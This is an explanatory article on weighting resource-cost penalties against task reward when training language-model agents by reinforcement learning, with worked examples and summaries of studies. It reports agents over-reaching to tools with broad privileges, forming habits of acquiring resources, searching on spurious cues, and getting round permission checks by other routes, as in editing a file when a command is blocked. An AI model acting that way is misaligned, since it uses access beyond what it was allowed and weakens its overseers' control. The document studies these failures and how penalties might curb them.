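# Weighting resource-cost penalties against task reward in agentic reinforcement learning

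## Why agents are charged for the resources they use

A language-model agent works through a task by running a command or calling a tool such as a search engine, reading the result and choosing the next step. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training shifts the model towards behaviour that scored well. In the simplest version, the score, or reward, depends only on whether the agent finished the task. Some developers also subtract a penalty for the resources the agent used: the tokens (word fragments) it generated, the tools it called, the access rights it exercised and the number of times it interrupted a person. The penalty must be large enough to change the agent's behaviour, but not so large that the agent learns to give up on tasks it could have done.

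An agent might be asked to repair a web service that keeps crashing. It can read the service's log, edit its configuration file and restart it. It can also request a larger server or administrator rights over the whole machine. If a mistyped memory setting is causing the crashes, the agent can fix it with an edit to the configuration file, but no edit will help if traffic has outgrown the machine.

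### How outcome reward trains an agent

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic reinforcement learning as training in which the language model is a policy inside a sequence of decisions. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action. The paper contrasts this with earlier training of language models, where an episode ended after one response. In its formal account, the agent receives a reward for completing the task, optional smaller rewards for progress at single steps, and zero otherwise. The reward for completing the task is called the outcome reward. For mathematics problems, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an outcome reward of 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 if it did not. For the crashing service, the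 outcome reward might be 1 if the service stays up for an hour after the repair.

A lone score is hard to learn from, because a success on an easy task and a success on a hard one look alike. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, deals with this by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times (64 times per question in the original experiments). One complete attempt, from the first action to the last, is a rollout. Training then works out a group-relative advantage for each rollout:

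$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes everything the model wrote in that rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

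Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that still subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. They objected that rewards vary little on tasks where nearly every rollout succeeds or nearly every rollout fails, so dividing by the spread gives those tasks extra weight. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), dropping the division makes updates noisier. The choice affects resource charges because rollouts in a group where all succeeded may differ only by a small charge, and the division magnifies that difference.

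Suppose the agent makes four attempts to fix the crashing service. In one, it reads the log, corrects the memory setting and restarts the service, using three calls. In another, it obtains administrator rights and uses forty calls to reinstall software until the service comes back. The other two attempts fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5, so Dr. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.5. Training therefore reinforces requesting administrator rights exactly as much as reading the log. If all four attempts had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and training would not favor any of them.

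The agent's resource use can still change during training. If the narrow repair works eight times in ten and the administrator's route works nine times in ten, rollouts that take the administrator's route will, on average, score above their group's mean, and training will move the agent towards that route. This happens however many resources the route uses, because outcome reward has no term for resource use.

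GRPO can also train a model to use more tokens without improving its performance on the task. It averages each response's training signal over the response's length, so a long incorrect response is penalized less per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues argued that this teaches models to write longer incorrect answers. When they removed both the length term and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, and trained a small model on competition mathematics, its incorrect answers became substantially shorter.

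### What agents spend when nobody charges them

Agents make many calls they don't need. *CARE-PO* (2026) examines 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for tool-using assistants. In 83% of the runs, at least one call could have been removed or merged with an adjacent call, and 68% of all calls could have been removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. The 68% figure depends on a judgement about which calls an answer needed, but it would have to be far too high for the waste to be minor.

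In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that unnecessary tool calls increased as models trained on outcome reward. When they changed the reward to balance correctness against tool efficiency, tool-call turns on mathematics benchmarks fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with accuracy maintained. This experiment is better evidence that the reward contributes to overuse than their comparison of finished models. In that comparison, four models trained by reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 tool calls on easy arithmetic problems, while six open models without that training averaged 0.86. Much of the difference comes from one of the four, which averaged 3.09 calls, and another averaged only 0.21.

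In *ASTRA* (2026), a project that generates training environments for agents, the effect was more severe. The full reward combines task completion with efficiency. Without the efficiency part, turns per rollout rose steeply, and training eventually collapsed because the sequences grew too long. With only the efficiency part, turns dropped sharply because the reward discouraged tool calls.

Outcome reward does not always inflate resource use. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on answer accuracy alone almost never used its image tools, staying near one call per sample. Outcome reward reinforces whatever the successful rollouts contained, so when a model rarely tries a tool, training has little tool use to reinforce.

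Telling an agent about a resource limit is a weak substitute for penalizing its resource use. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained an agent on task success alone. Its prompt displayed the total and remaining budget at every turn, but the budget never affected the reward. The agent used more resources on harder tasks but about the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated.

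### What the charges protect

The most common penalty is on compute, measured in tokens, steps (turns taken by the agent) or tool calls. It saves money and time, and occasionally protects accuracy. Zeng and colleagues found that giving Gemini 3 a tool lowered its score from 98.0% to 86.5% on arithmetic problems it could usually solve unaided. They attribute such losses to needless calls cluttering the model's context. For the agent repairing the service, the forty-call reinstallation would draw the largest compute penalty, regardless of the rights it required.

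Penalizing agents for the authority they use protects security. The penalty is based on least privilege, the principle that a process should use only the authority its current function needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) takes this principle from classical computer security. By its definition, an agent can reach a correct result and still go wrong, for instance by reading unrelated records or changing files outside the task. A compute penalty would miss most of these errors. A single command run with administrator rights may fix a problem with the fewest tokens, but it can also do the most damage if the agent has misread a log or an attacker has planted instructions in it.

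Requests to a person use up human attention, which runs out quickly. Tu and Tu cite a finding by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that users accepted about 93% of manual permission prompts. That could mean the agents mostly asked for reasonable things, or that people had stopped reading the prompts. If they had stopped reading, each further prompt interrupts them and adds very little oversight. But penalizing requests needs more care than penalizing tokens, since an agent that learns not to ask may go ahead with whatever access it already has.

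Developers can also enforce limits from outside, with spending caps, permission checks and sandboxes (sealed environments that contain an agent's actions). Tu and Tu do not propose to drop these limits, but they argue for training as well because a permission check covers only the kinds of action that its designers or its training associated with risk. An agent can often reach the same result another way, such as by editing a file instead of running a blocked command. An external cap stops an agent that has run out of budget, but it does not make the agent use the budget well. A charge in the reward acts earlier, by influencing which actions the agent proposes.

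### Acquisition as a habit

Another reason to charge agents for resources concerns safety more than money. Extra resources help with almost any task. Lamb and colleagues found that success generally rose as agents used more steps, tokens and calls. When an agent trains on thousands of different tasks, the better-equipped rollouts may succeed slightly more often in many of them. Training may then teach the agent a general habit of acquiring resources, such as getting the larger server and administrator rights before looking at the problem. Theorists of power-seeking make a broader version of this argument, but for language-model agents it is still a conjecture, and the closest experiments concern search engines and image tools.

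Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which a Python interpreter helps. They attached a meaningless tag resembling a web-index entry to every factual question. When they then put the same tag on grade-school arithmetic problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. Training had not penalized unneeded searches when the answer was correct, and the agent had learned to search when it saw the tag rather than when it needed information. The effect appeared only for search, which the agent had learned to use well, and was far weaker when the tag suggested programming rather than search.

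Such habits can also persist after the incentive that created them is removed. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, some models trained first with a reward for tool use and then with a reward only for correct answers. They still made three to five tool calls per sample in the second stage.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents often use tools with broader access rights than a task needs. The study gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three with broader privileges, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the models used a broader tool in more than 30% of cases. Infrastructure work, the category nearest to the crashing service, was among the worst. DeepSeek-V3.2 over-reached in 46.4% of those cases, though Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so in only 7.1%. Models over-reached more often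 after temporary errors that had nothing to do with privilege. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in 5 cases, but in 35 it did so after two different narrow tools had returned errors. Because these were finished models with long and varied training, the study doesn't show whether outcome reward taught them to over-reach.

### Acquiring only what the task needs

A charge should produce conditional acquisition, meaning that the agent acquires a resource or an access right only when it cannot do the task without it. *Spurious Tool Use* applies a similar test to tool calls, counting a call as necessary if a competent model could not answer correctly without that tool. In practice, an agent seldom knows in advance what a task requires. The definition of over-reach in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* allows for this by counting a choice as over-privileged only while there is a narrower, sufficient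 tool that the agent has not yet ruled out.

If restarting the crashing service fails because of a network timeout, the agent should try again or try another narrow tool, not ask for administrator rights. If the settings are correct and the log shows ordinary traffic exhausting the machine's memory, the agent should request the larger server, and not doing so is a failure. Low average resource use is poor evidence that an agent acquires resources only when the task requires them, because an agent could halve its server requests by dropping half of them at random. The better measure is the difference between how often it acquires resources when the task requires them and how often it does so when the task does not.

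*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sketches a system based on this idea. The agent has little authority by default and can request more when a task needs it, at a cost that rises with the power of what it holds. The extra authority ends when its lease expires. Under the proposal, the agent must also see these costs while it plans, on the grounds that a planner cannot reliably limit its use of privilege if it cannot tell which options use more.

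Whether a penalty in the training reward leads an agent to use fewer resources depends on its size, which sets how much task success the agent should be willing to give up to avoid one more tool call or access right. It also depends on whether the penalty applies to the quantity that matters. If the penalty is per tool call, an agent can put forty commands into a single script and be penalised for only one call. A penalty that works today may also stop working as agents improve, because a more capable agent can do more with a larger server, and the reward it stands to gain may grow while the penalty stays the same.

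## What the size of a penalty means

The simplest way to charge an agent is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for every unit of a resource it uses:

$$R = V \cdot S - \lambda \cdot C$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the rollout completed the task and 0 otherwise, $V$ is the reward for completing the task, and $C$ is the resource cost, such as the number of tool calls. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is the reward the agent loses per unit of cost. With $V = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, ten units of cost cancel the reward for completing the task.

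### When a resource is worth its price

Suppose the agent repairing the crashing service can keep working on the machine it has or request a larger one. On the present machine it succeeds with probability $p_0$ at an expected cost of $c_0$. On the larger one it succeeds with probability $p_1$ at an expected cost of $c_1$. Its expected reward is $Vp_0 - \lambda c_0$ without the request and $Vp_1 - \lambda c_1$ with it. Writing $\Delta p$ for $p_1 - p_0$ and $\Delta c$ for $c_1 - c_0$, the request brings more reward exactly when

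$$V\,\Delta p > \lambda\,\Delta c$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, and requesting the larger server adds 2 units of cost and raises the chance of success by 0.15. If the reward for success, $V$, is 1, the request raises the expected task reward by 0.15 but incurs a penalty of 0.20, so a policy that maximizes reward does not make it. If $V = 2$, the expected gain is 0.30 and the penalty is still 0.20, so the policy makes the request. Doubling both $\lambda$ and $V$ changes no decisions because only their ratio matters, so the size of $\lambda$ means little unless $V$ is also known.

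An exchange rate also produces ties. At $V = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a success that used 12 units and a failure that used 2 both earn −0.2. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to use image and search tools sparingly, calls this "semantic ambiguity" and counts it against any reward that adds accuracy and tool use together. But the tie follows from valuing a success at ten units. A developer who thinks a success that used many units is clearly better than a failure that used few can lower the weight or penalize only the rollouts that succeed.

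### Worth against need

The inequality does not include whether the agent could do the task without the resource, so a penalty alone does not produce conditional acquisition, where the agent acquires a resource only if the task requires it. Suppose the service will stay up only after the agent rebuilds a search index, which takes three hours on its current machine and twenty minutes on a larger one. The agent does not need the larger machine. If it has all day, $\Delta p$ is zero, and at any positive weight it gets a higher net reward by not requesting the larger machine.

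But if the training environment ends every attempt after three and a half hours, some slow rebuilds will run out of time. If that lowers the success rate from 95% to 70%, requesting the larger machine adds 0.25 to the expected reward for a penalty of 0.20, so the agent requests it. A penalty on waiting can have the same effect without a deadline. If each turn carries a penalty of 0.01 and the larger machine saves thirty turns, the agent avoids 0.30 in penalties by accepting one of 0.20, so it requests the machine even though it could have managed without it.

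The table applies the same price to four invented tasks, with $V = 1$ and a charge of 0.20 for the server.

| Task | Success without the server | Success with it | Needed? | Requested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistyped setting | 95% | 95% | No | No |
| Rebuild the index before a deadline | 70% | 95% | No | Yes |
| Handle traffic that has outgrown the machine | 0% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Handle that traffic and also find an obscure fault | 0% | 15% | Yes | No |

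The agent requests a server it doesn't need for the index, and gives up on the last task, which it could sometimes have completed. No other penalty weight corrects both mistakes, because the unneeded server adds 25 points of success and the one needed for the last task adds only 15. A penalty weight can make the agent request all the resources it needs and no others only when every needed resource adds more success per unit of cost than every unneeded one. That may be roughly true of training sets where each tool is either useless or indispensable, but it isn't true where tools help to varying degrees.

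Charging only successful rollouts fixes the last row. The expected reward becomes $p\,(V - \lambda C)$, so when success is impossible without the server, the agent requests it at any charge below $V$, even for a 15% chance of success. A charge above about 0.26 discourages the request for the index, and a charge of 0.30 would get all four rows right. Raising the charge further brings the agent closer to making requests only when strictly necessary, but it also makes the agent give up large gains in its chance of success. At 0.80, the agent would prefer a 20% chance of success without the server to a 90% chance with it.

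*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) is a rough test of whether a flat reward term separates tasks that need a tool from those that don't. The study trained vision-language models that could crop and zoom into images, and separately tracked the questions a model failed without the tool and those it already answered correctly. One variant added a bonus of 0.1 to correct answers that used the tool, which is a penalty with the sign reversed. In Qwen2.5-VL, the bonus substantially increased tool calls on both kinds of question. The training variants mattered much less in Qwen3-VL, which was already familiar with cropping and zooming. A penalty might separate the two kinds of question better than the bonus did, but the result fits the inequality, since a flat term moves the threshold for every task.

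### Where spending stops

With tokens, the agent decides how much to use, not just whether to use any. If $\text{Acc}(L)$ is the accuracy a model reaches with $L$ tokens and $V$ is 1, the expected reward is $\text{Acc}(L) - \lambda L$. On a curve of diminishing returns, that reward peaks where

$$\frac{d\,\text{Acc}}{dL} = \lambda$$

The model should keep writing while another token adds more than $\lambda$ to its chance of being right, and stop when another token adds less. Suppose accuracy climbs to 80% at 4,000 tokens along the curve $0.8 - 0.8(1 - L/4000)^2$ and then stays flat. The best stopping points are:

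| Weight per token | Tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 or more | 80% |
| 0.00001 | 3,900 | 79.95% |
| 0.0001 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 0.0002 | 2,000 | 60% |
| 0.0004 | 0 | 0% |

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, use the marginal condition to argue against fixed weights. They assume that accuracy rises with length up to some point and then stays flat. The slope has fallen to zero by that point, so it can equal a positive $\lambda$ only at a shorter length, and the model stops before reaching its best accuracy.

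The argument is valid for a smooth curve, though the loss can be tiny. In the table, the smallest positive weight saves 100 tokens and lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. If accuracy rises in a jump, there may be no loss. For example, suppose a task takes exactly five tool calls and succeeds 90% of the time once the agent has made them. At any weight below 0.18, the best policy is to make all five calls and then stop. The argument therefore applies more to long reasoning, where returns diminish slowly, than to calls or access rights that a task either requires or doesn't.

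Their remedy is to change the weight during training. It starts negative, which rewards the model for length while accuracy is still improving. Once accuracy levels off, the weight turns positive and grows with every step. Their system gives the early bonus only to informative tokens in wrong answers and penalizes filler from the start.

They also give a proof that the schedule earns at least as much reward as a fixed weight. But the proof scores both outcomes at the schedule's final weight, and the schedule's length is by construction the best for that weight. Once the final weight is positive, the model again stops where the slope equals that weight. If the schedule helps, either the model learned something in early exploration that survives the later compression, or the final weight was low. Because the weight keeps rising, its final value depends on when the developer ends the run.

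A developer who sets $\lambda$ to 0.0001 makes a thousand extra tokens count as much as losing ten points of accuracy, so stopping at 75% instead of 80% to save tokens is the trade the developer asked for. The lost accuracy is a defect only if the developer wanted accuracy first and brevity second. No fixed weight expresses that preference, and a weight that training adjusts to hold an accuracy target suits it better.

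Real accuracy curves can also slope downwards. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Among the responses that hit the limit before finishing their reasoning, 23.2% already contained the right answer, which the model had kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens. They then trained the model with a penalty on tokens written after its answer had settled. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from about 45% to 52%, and responses became 52.8% shorter. Some of the accuracy gain presumably comes from the reinforcement learning itself, because the comparison is with the model before that training.

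*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) varied the penalty weight on tool calls and found that a moderate penalty improved accuracy and an overly large one reduced it. A penalty can raise accuracy when the model trained without it makes more tool calls than the number that maximizes accuracy, even though a perfectly optimized policy under the same penalty would make fewer than that number.

### Why the best policy changes

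Developers sometimes add terms to a reward only to speed up learning, without meaning to change what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. Let $\Phi$, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number. On each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the developer may add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

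where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later reward. These additions leave the best policy unchanged. The reason is easiest to see with $\gamma = 1$. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so over a whole rollout everything cancels except the potentials of the last and first states. If all rollouts start in the same state and end at the same potential, they all receive the same total.

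A penalty for using the larger server would have this form only if it were returned to the agent at the end of the episode, and resource penalties are not returned. At $\lambda = 0.1$ per call, the total penalty is 0.3 for a three-call repair and 4.0 for a forty-call repair. With $V = 1$, the forty-call repair has a net reward of −3.0, which is worse than giving up immediately.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any addition to the reward without the potential form may make an inferior policy the best one, unless the developer can assume more about the environment. A resource penalty is meant to change the best policy, so no theorem guarantees that task success is preserved, and the size of the penalty matters. Multiplying $\lambda$ by a hundred can teach the agent to do nothing, although the same change to $\Phi$ would leave the best policy unchanged.

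Flat bonuses carry the same risk in the other direction. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a study of agents that reason about images, added an explicit reward for tool use. The share of rollouts with at least one tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, while accuracy improved only modestly.

### When normalization cancels the weight

So far the weight has determined which policy earns the most reward. Training has to get to that policy through updates, and GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation before it makes one. If every rollout in a group succeeds, rollout $i$ earns $V - \lambda C_i$. Subtracting the mean removes $V$, and the standard deviation of the rewards is $\lambda$ times $\sigma_C$, the standard deviation of the costs. The advantage is then

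$$A_i = \frac{-\lambda\,(C_i - \bar{C})}{\lambda\,\sigma_C} = -\frac{C_i - \bar{C}}{\sigma_C}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the group's average cost. The weight has cancelled. Four successful rollouts with costs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 show the effect, next to Dr. GRPO, the variant by Liu and colleagues that skips the division.

| Cost | GRPO, λ = 0.1 | GRPO, λ = 0.001 | Dr. GRPO, λ = 0.1 | Dr. GRPO, λ = 0.001 |
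|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +0.3 | +0.003 |
| 4 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.1 | +0.001 |
| 6 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.1 | −0.001 |
| 8 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.3 | −0.003 |

When all of an agent's attempts at a task earn the same task reward, a penalty a hundred times smaller has nearly the same effect under GRPO, because dividing by the spread of rewards in the group cancels the penalty weight $\lambda$. Chang and colleagues derived this for their own penalty. They add that the cancellation is only approximate, because GRPO adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the spread in penalties has to be much larger than that constant. At exactly $\lambda = 0$ the group contributes nothing to training, as *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out for any group with identical rewards. A developer who adds a very small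 penalty to start cautiously may therefore get the effect of a large one on every task the agent has mastered.

A small penalty has much less effect in groups with both successes and failures than in groups where every rollout succeeds. If the rollouts that cost 2 and 6 had failed, the spread of rewards at $\lambda = 0.001$ would come almost entirely from success and failure. The advantage of the success that cost 4 would be only 0.008 higher than that of the success that cost 8. When all four rollouts succeeded, the gap between those two was 1.79, more than two hundred times as large.

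Yan and colleagues derived the mixed case, but they went too far in concluding that rewards which add accuracy and tool cost "fundamentally fail" to curb needless calls. Their derivation divides by the spread in accuracy, so it doesn't apply to groups where every rollout succeeds and the spread is zero. Needless calls are easiest to expose in those groups. This gap was also hard to see at first in their training data, because they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts.

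Within a group of successful rollouts, normalization still ranks those that use less of the resource above those that use more, but it upsets the balance between tasks. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, warns that giving extra weight to groups with little reward spread can distort training when the scale of a reward expresses a priority. In the examples above at $\lambda = 0.001$, GRPO multiplies reward differences by about 450 in the all-success group and by 2 in the mixed one. If habits carry over between tasks, the pressure to use less of the resource on easy tasks could outweigh the evidence from hard tasks that the resource was worth using.

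*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two rollouts per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. With $V = 1$, a success that cost 8, paired with a failure that cost 2, gets the same positive advantage at every penalty weight below one sixth. Above one sixth, the failure gets that advantage instead.

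In practice the weight does not cancel completely. Chang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model under GRPO for 250 steps with penalties of 0.0002 and 0.0005 per redundant token. The lower weight gave 4.0% higher accuracy but a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. Some difference is to be expected on mathematics problems that a small model often fails, because many of its groups will contain both correct and incorrect answers.

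Developers can keep control of the weight in several ways, such as using Dr. GRPO or changing which groups count. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) characterizes DAPO as doing the latter. Chang and colleagues chose DAPO, which discards groups in which all rollouts succeeded or all failed. The weight then keeps its influence, but training no longer penalizes the agent on tasks it always completes. They report that DAPO shortened responses in 50 steps as much as GRPO did in 600. They credit this speed to a separate penalty on overlong responses, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the weight cancelling.

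*GDPO* (2026) and *ParaAgent* (2026) standardize each reward separately before combining them. Yan and colleagues do this too, and compare tool use only among correct rollouts. The weight then multiplies an already standardized term, so it still has an effect in groups where every rollout succeeded, but it no longer sets a fixed penalty per unit of resource use. For example, a linear penalty on resource use of 2, 4, 6 and 8 units has the same effect as one on 20, 40, 60 and 80 units.

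The weight of 0.15 that Yan and colleagues chose therefore sets how much the comparison of tool use counts relative to the comparison of accuracy. It does not equate one tool call with 0.15 of a success. Accuracy on reasoning questions about charts was 51.0% with no penalty, 52.7% with a weight of 0.10, 54.1% with 0.15 and 51.5% with 0.20. Yan and colleagues describe 0.20 as too aggressive, though it still produced better results than no penalty on four of five benchmarks.

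### Negative credit without a penalty

Training can discourage tool calls even when $\lambda$ is zero. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a multi-turn form of GRPO that counts a rollout's reward once per turn when computing the mean and standard deviation, and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. These advantages sum to zero over turns, but not necessarily over tool-call tokens. The paper proves that the total credit for tool-call tokens is negative exactly when failed rollouts have more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones.

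Suppose four rollouts take four turns each, and three succeed. The successful rollouts use 10 tool-call tokens per turn and the failed one uses 20. The advantages are +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. Summed over the tool-call tokens, these come to about +69 for the three successes and −139 for the failure, so tool-call tokens get negative total credit even though most of the rollouts succeeded.

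Averaging over all tokens in training adds to this by giving long rollouts more influence, and failed rollouts tend to be long because agents call tools again after an error. In the paper's measurements, weighting by length turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

Qwen2.5-3B, trained on mathematics problems under this hidden penalty, kept using tools about as often as before, so the penalty did not act like a larger $\lambda$. But fewer of the model's calls ran successfully, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of a reference without tools. The researchers' correction raises the advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group by the same amount until the average is no longer negative. Together with two other changes, it improved the model's average accuracy by 3.61 percentage points. If a developer also penalized tool calls on purpose, the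 correction would offset part of that penalty, because it adjusts the total advantage, which includes both penalties.

Tool use can also fall without a penalty. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, it dropped towards zero under standard training while accuracy improved. If tool calls fall after a developer adds a penalty, that is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused the fall, unless the developer also trains the same agent with the penalty weight set to zero for comparison.

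## How developers choose the weight by hand

The most direct way to set a penalty weight is to pick a number before training and keep it. But the same number may not suit every kind of task, since research depends on searching and scheduling may not require it.

Developers can avoid choosing one compromise weight for every kind of work by training a separate expert model on each. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built its largest model this way in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It used reinforcement learning to train five experts, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and then merged their parameters into one model. With this method, a developer can set a different penalty weight for each expert, though no single weight then describes the merged model. The team also fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations, and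 this kind of training applies no penalty to the calls the model learns to copy. The finished model's habits therefore depend on those demonstrations as well as on any penalty used to train the experts.

A developer also decides which rollouts to penalize and how much to relax the penalty on hard tasks. In some experiments, these decisions mattered at least as much as the weight itself.

### Charging only successful attempts

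Penalizing resource use on every rollout can lead an agent to give up on a task it could sometimes complete, such as repairing the web service when it has both heavy traffic and an obscure fault. A success-gated penalty, which applies only to rollouts that complete the task, removes this incentive. As long as the total penalty is smaller than the reward for success, every success also receives a higher total reward than every failure.

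Under GRPO, a tiny weight on an ungated penalty gives little protection on the hardest tasks. When every attempt at a task fails, the weight cancels out, as it does when every attempt succeeds, so training reinforces the quickest failure, which is often one in which the agent gave up. With gating, all the failed attempts earn 0 and the group has no effect on training.

The drawback of gating is that it doesn't penalize failed attempts for the resources they use. An agent that obtains administrator rights, makes forty calls and still fails gets the same reward as one that reads the log and stops, so it has no incentive to recognize a hopeless task early. That may be tolerable for tokens and searches, where the loss is money, but it is harder to accept for access rights, whose weights developers also set by hand, because an agent can do damage with them whether or not it finishes the task.

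In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a bonus instead of a penalty. They trained a question-answering agent that is told at the start how many searches it may make, between one and five during training. Only correct answers earn the bonus, which is the product of two fractions. The first is the share of the search budget left unused. The second places the rollout on a scale set by the correct rollouts on the same question, from 1 for the fewest searches to 0 for the most. If three correct rollouts use one, two and four searches from a budget of five, their bonuses are 0.8, 0.4 and 0 before weighting.

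A gated bonus could still teach an agent to answer too soon, since a hasty answer is sometimes right. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained a second agent without the bonus. They tested both agents with a budget of five searches on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent with the bonus missed 77 questions that the other answered correctly, and in 41 of those (0.33% of the test) it had stopped with searches left. It also correctly answered 417 questions that the other missed. The count of 41 leaves out questions that both agents missed but might have answered with more searching. Still, it is good evidence that this bonus did not cause widespread early stopping.

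### An allowance that grows with the task

A uniform charge per call falls most heavily on tasks that need many calls. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, charge the agent only for calls beyond an allowance. They trained models on 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and an online shop. Each tool-use task in their generated data has a reference solution, so they know how many calls it should take. The allowance $B$ is that number plus half of it again, rounded up. A four-call task allows six calls and a ten-call task allows fifteen. If the agent makes $n$ calls, it loses

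$$0.15 \times 0.5 \times \frac{\max(0,\; n - B)}{B}$$

Abdelaziz and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.15, well below the weights of 0.5 on valid calls and completed steps, so that it would not suppress exploration early in training. The total reward can reach 1.3. On a four-call task, the seventh call reduces the reward by 0.0125, while completing one of the four required steps adds 0.125. If the other terms of the reward stay the same, a seventh call raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 10% chance of completing a missing step.

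The weight of 0.15 is a poor guide to how much a needless call reduces the reward, because other terms also penalize calls. One term, worth up to 0.2, measures the share of the agent's calls that go to tools in the reference solution. An agent that makes the four right calls and adds one to an unlisted tool loses 0.04 on this term, about three times the explicit penalty for a seventh call, even though it is still within its allowance. The training data also includes requests that need no tool, and on those a single call loses the entire reward of 1.

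This penalty also applies to failed rollouts. The agent still gains little by giving up, because the allowance exempts the first calls from the explicit penalty and the reward gives partial credit for each completed step.

Abdelaziz and colleagues write that removing the efficiency penalty lowers scores by about 9 points in total over three benchmarks, but their results for Qwen3-4B show a loss of 5.7 points. The larger figure matches the loss for another variant, which kept the penalty but cut the allowance to the number of calls in the reference solution.

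| Reward | Multi-turn function calling | Customer-service tasks | General tool-use skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

The strict penalty did worse overall than no penalty, which supports leaving the agent some room to explore. But cutting the allowance also raised the penalty for each excess call on a four-call task from 0.0125 to about 0.019, and that increase could explain part of the harm. Chance could also explain part of it, because Qwen3-4B's function-calling score fell by about as much, 6.4 points, when the researchers generated the training data with a different model, and they described those results as "within noise".

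Developers need a reference solution to set this kind of allowance. They have one when they generate the tasks themselves, but when an agent repairs a real service, nobody knows how many calls a fault should take.

### A lower charge on hard tasks

Developers can use the agent's own success rate in place of the missing reference. Sun and colleagues multiply the weight on their bonus by the share of correct rollouts in the group. The bonus has its full weight on a question the agent always gets right, and a quarter of that weight on one it gets right a quarter of the time, where accuracy dominates the reward.

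They compared this rule with fixed weights by training Qwen3-4B under each and testing it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The last column below is accuracy divided by the number of correct answers per search.

| Weight on the bonus | Accuracy | Correct answers per search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 34.8% | 0.226 | 1.54 |
| Fixed at half the maximum | 36.6% | 0.334 | 1.10 |
| Fixed at the maximum | 35.4% | 0.328 | 1.08 |
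| Scaled by success rate | 37.5% | 0.342 | 1.10 |

All three positive weights cut searches by nearly 30%, and doubling the fixed weight saved only another 0.02 searches per question. The cancellation of the weight under GRPO would produce a pattern like this, although the experiment does not isolate that cause. The choice of weight affected accuracy more. The scaled weight was the most accurate, but it led the fixed half weight by only 0.9 points, on one model and one benchmark. Correct answers per search fell from 0.342 with the scaled weight to 0.328 with the maximum fixed weight, although Sun and colleagues write that they rose, because correct answers fell by a larger proportion than searches.

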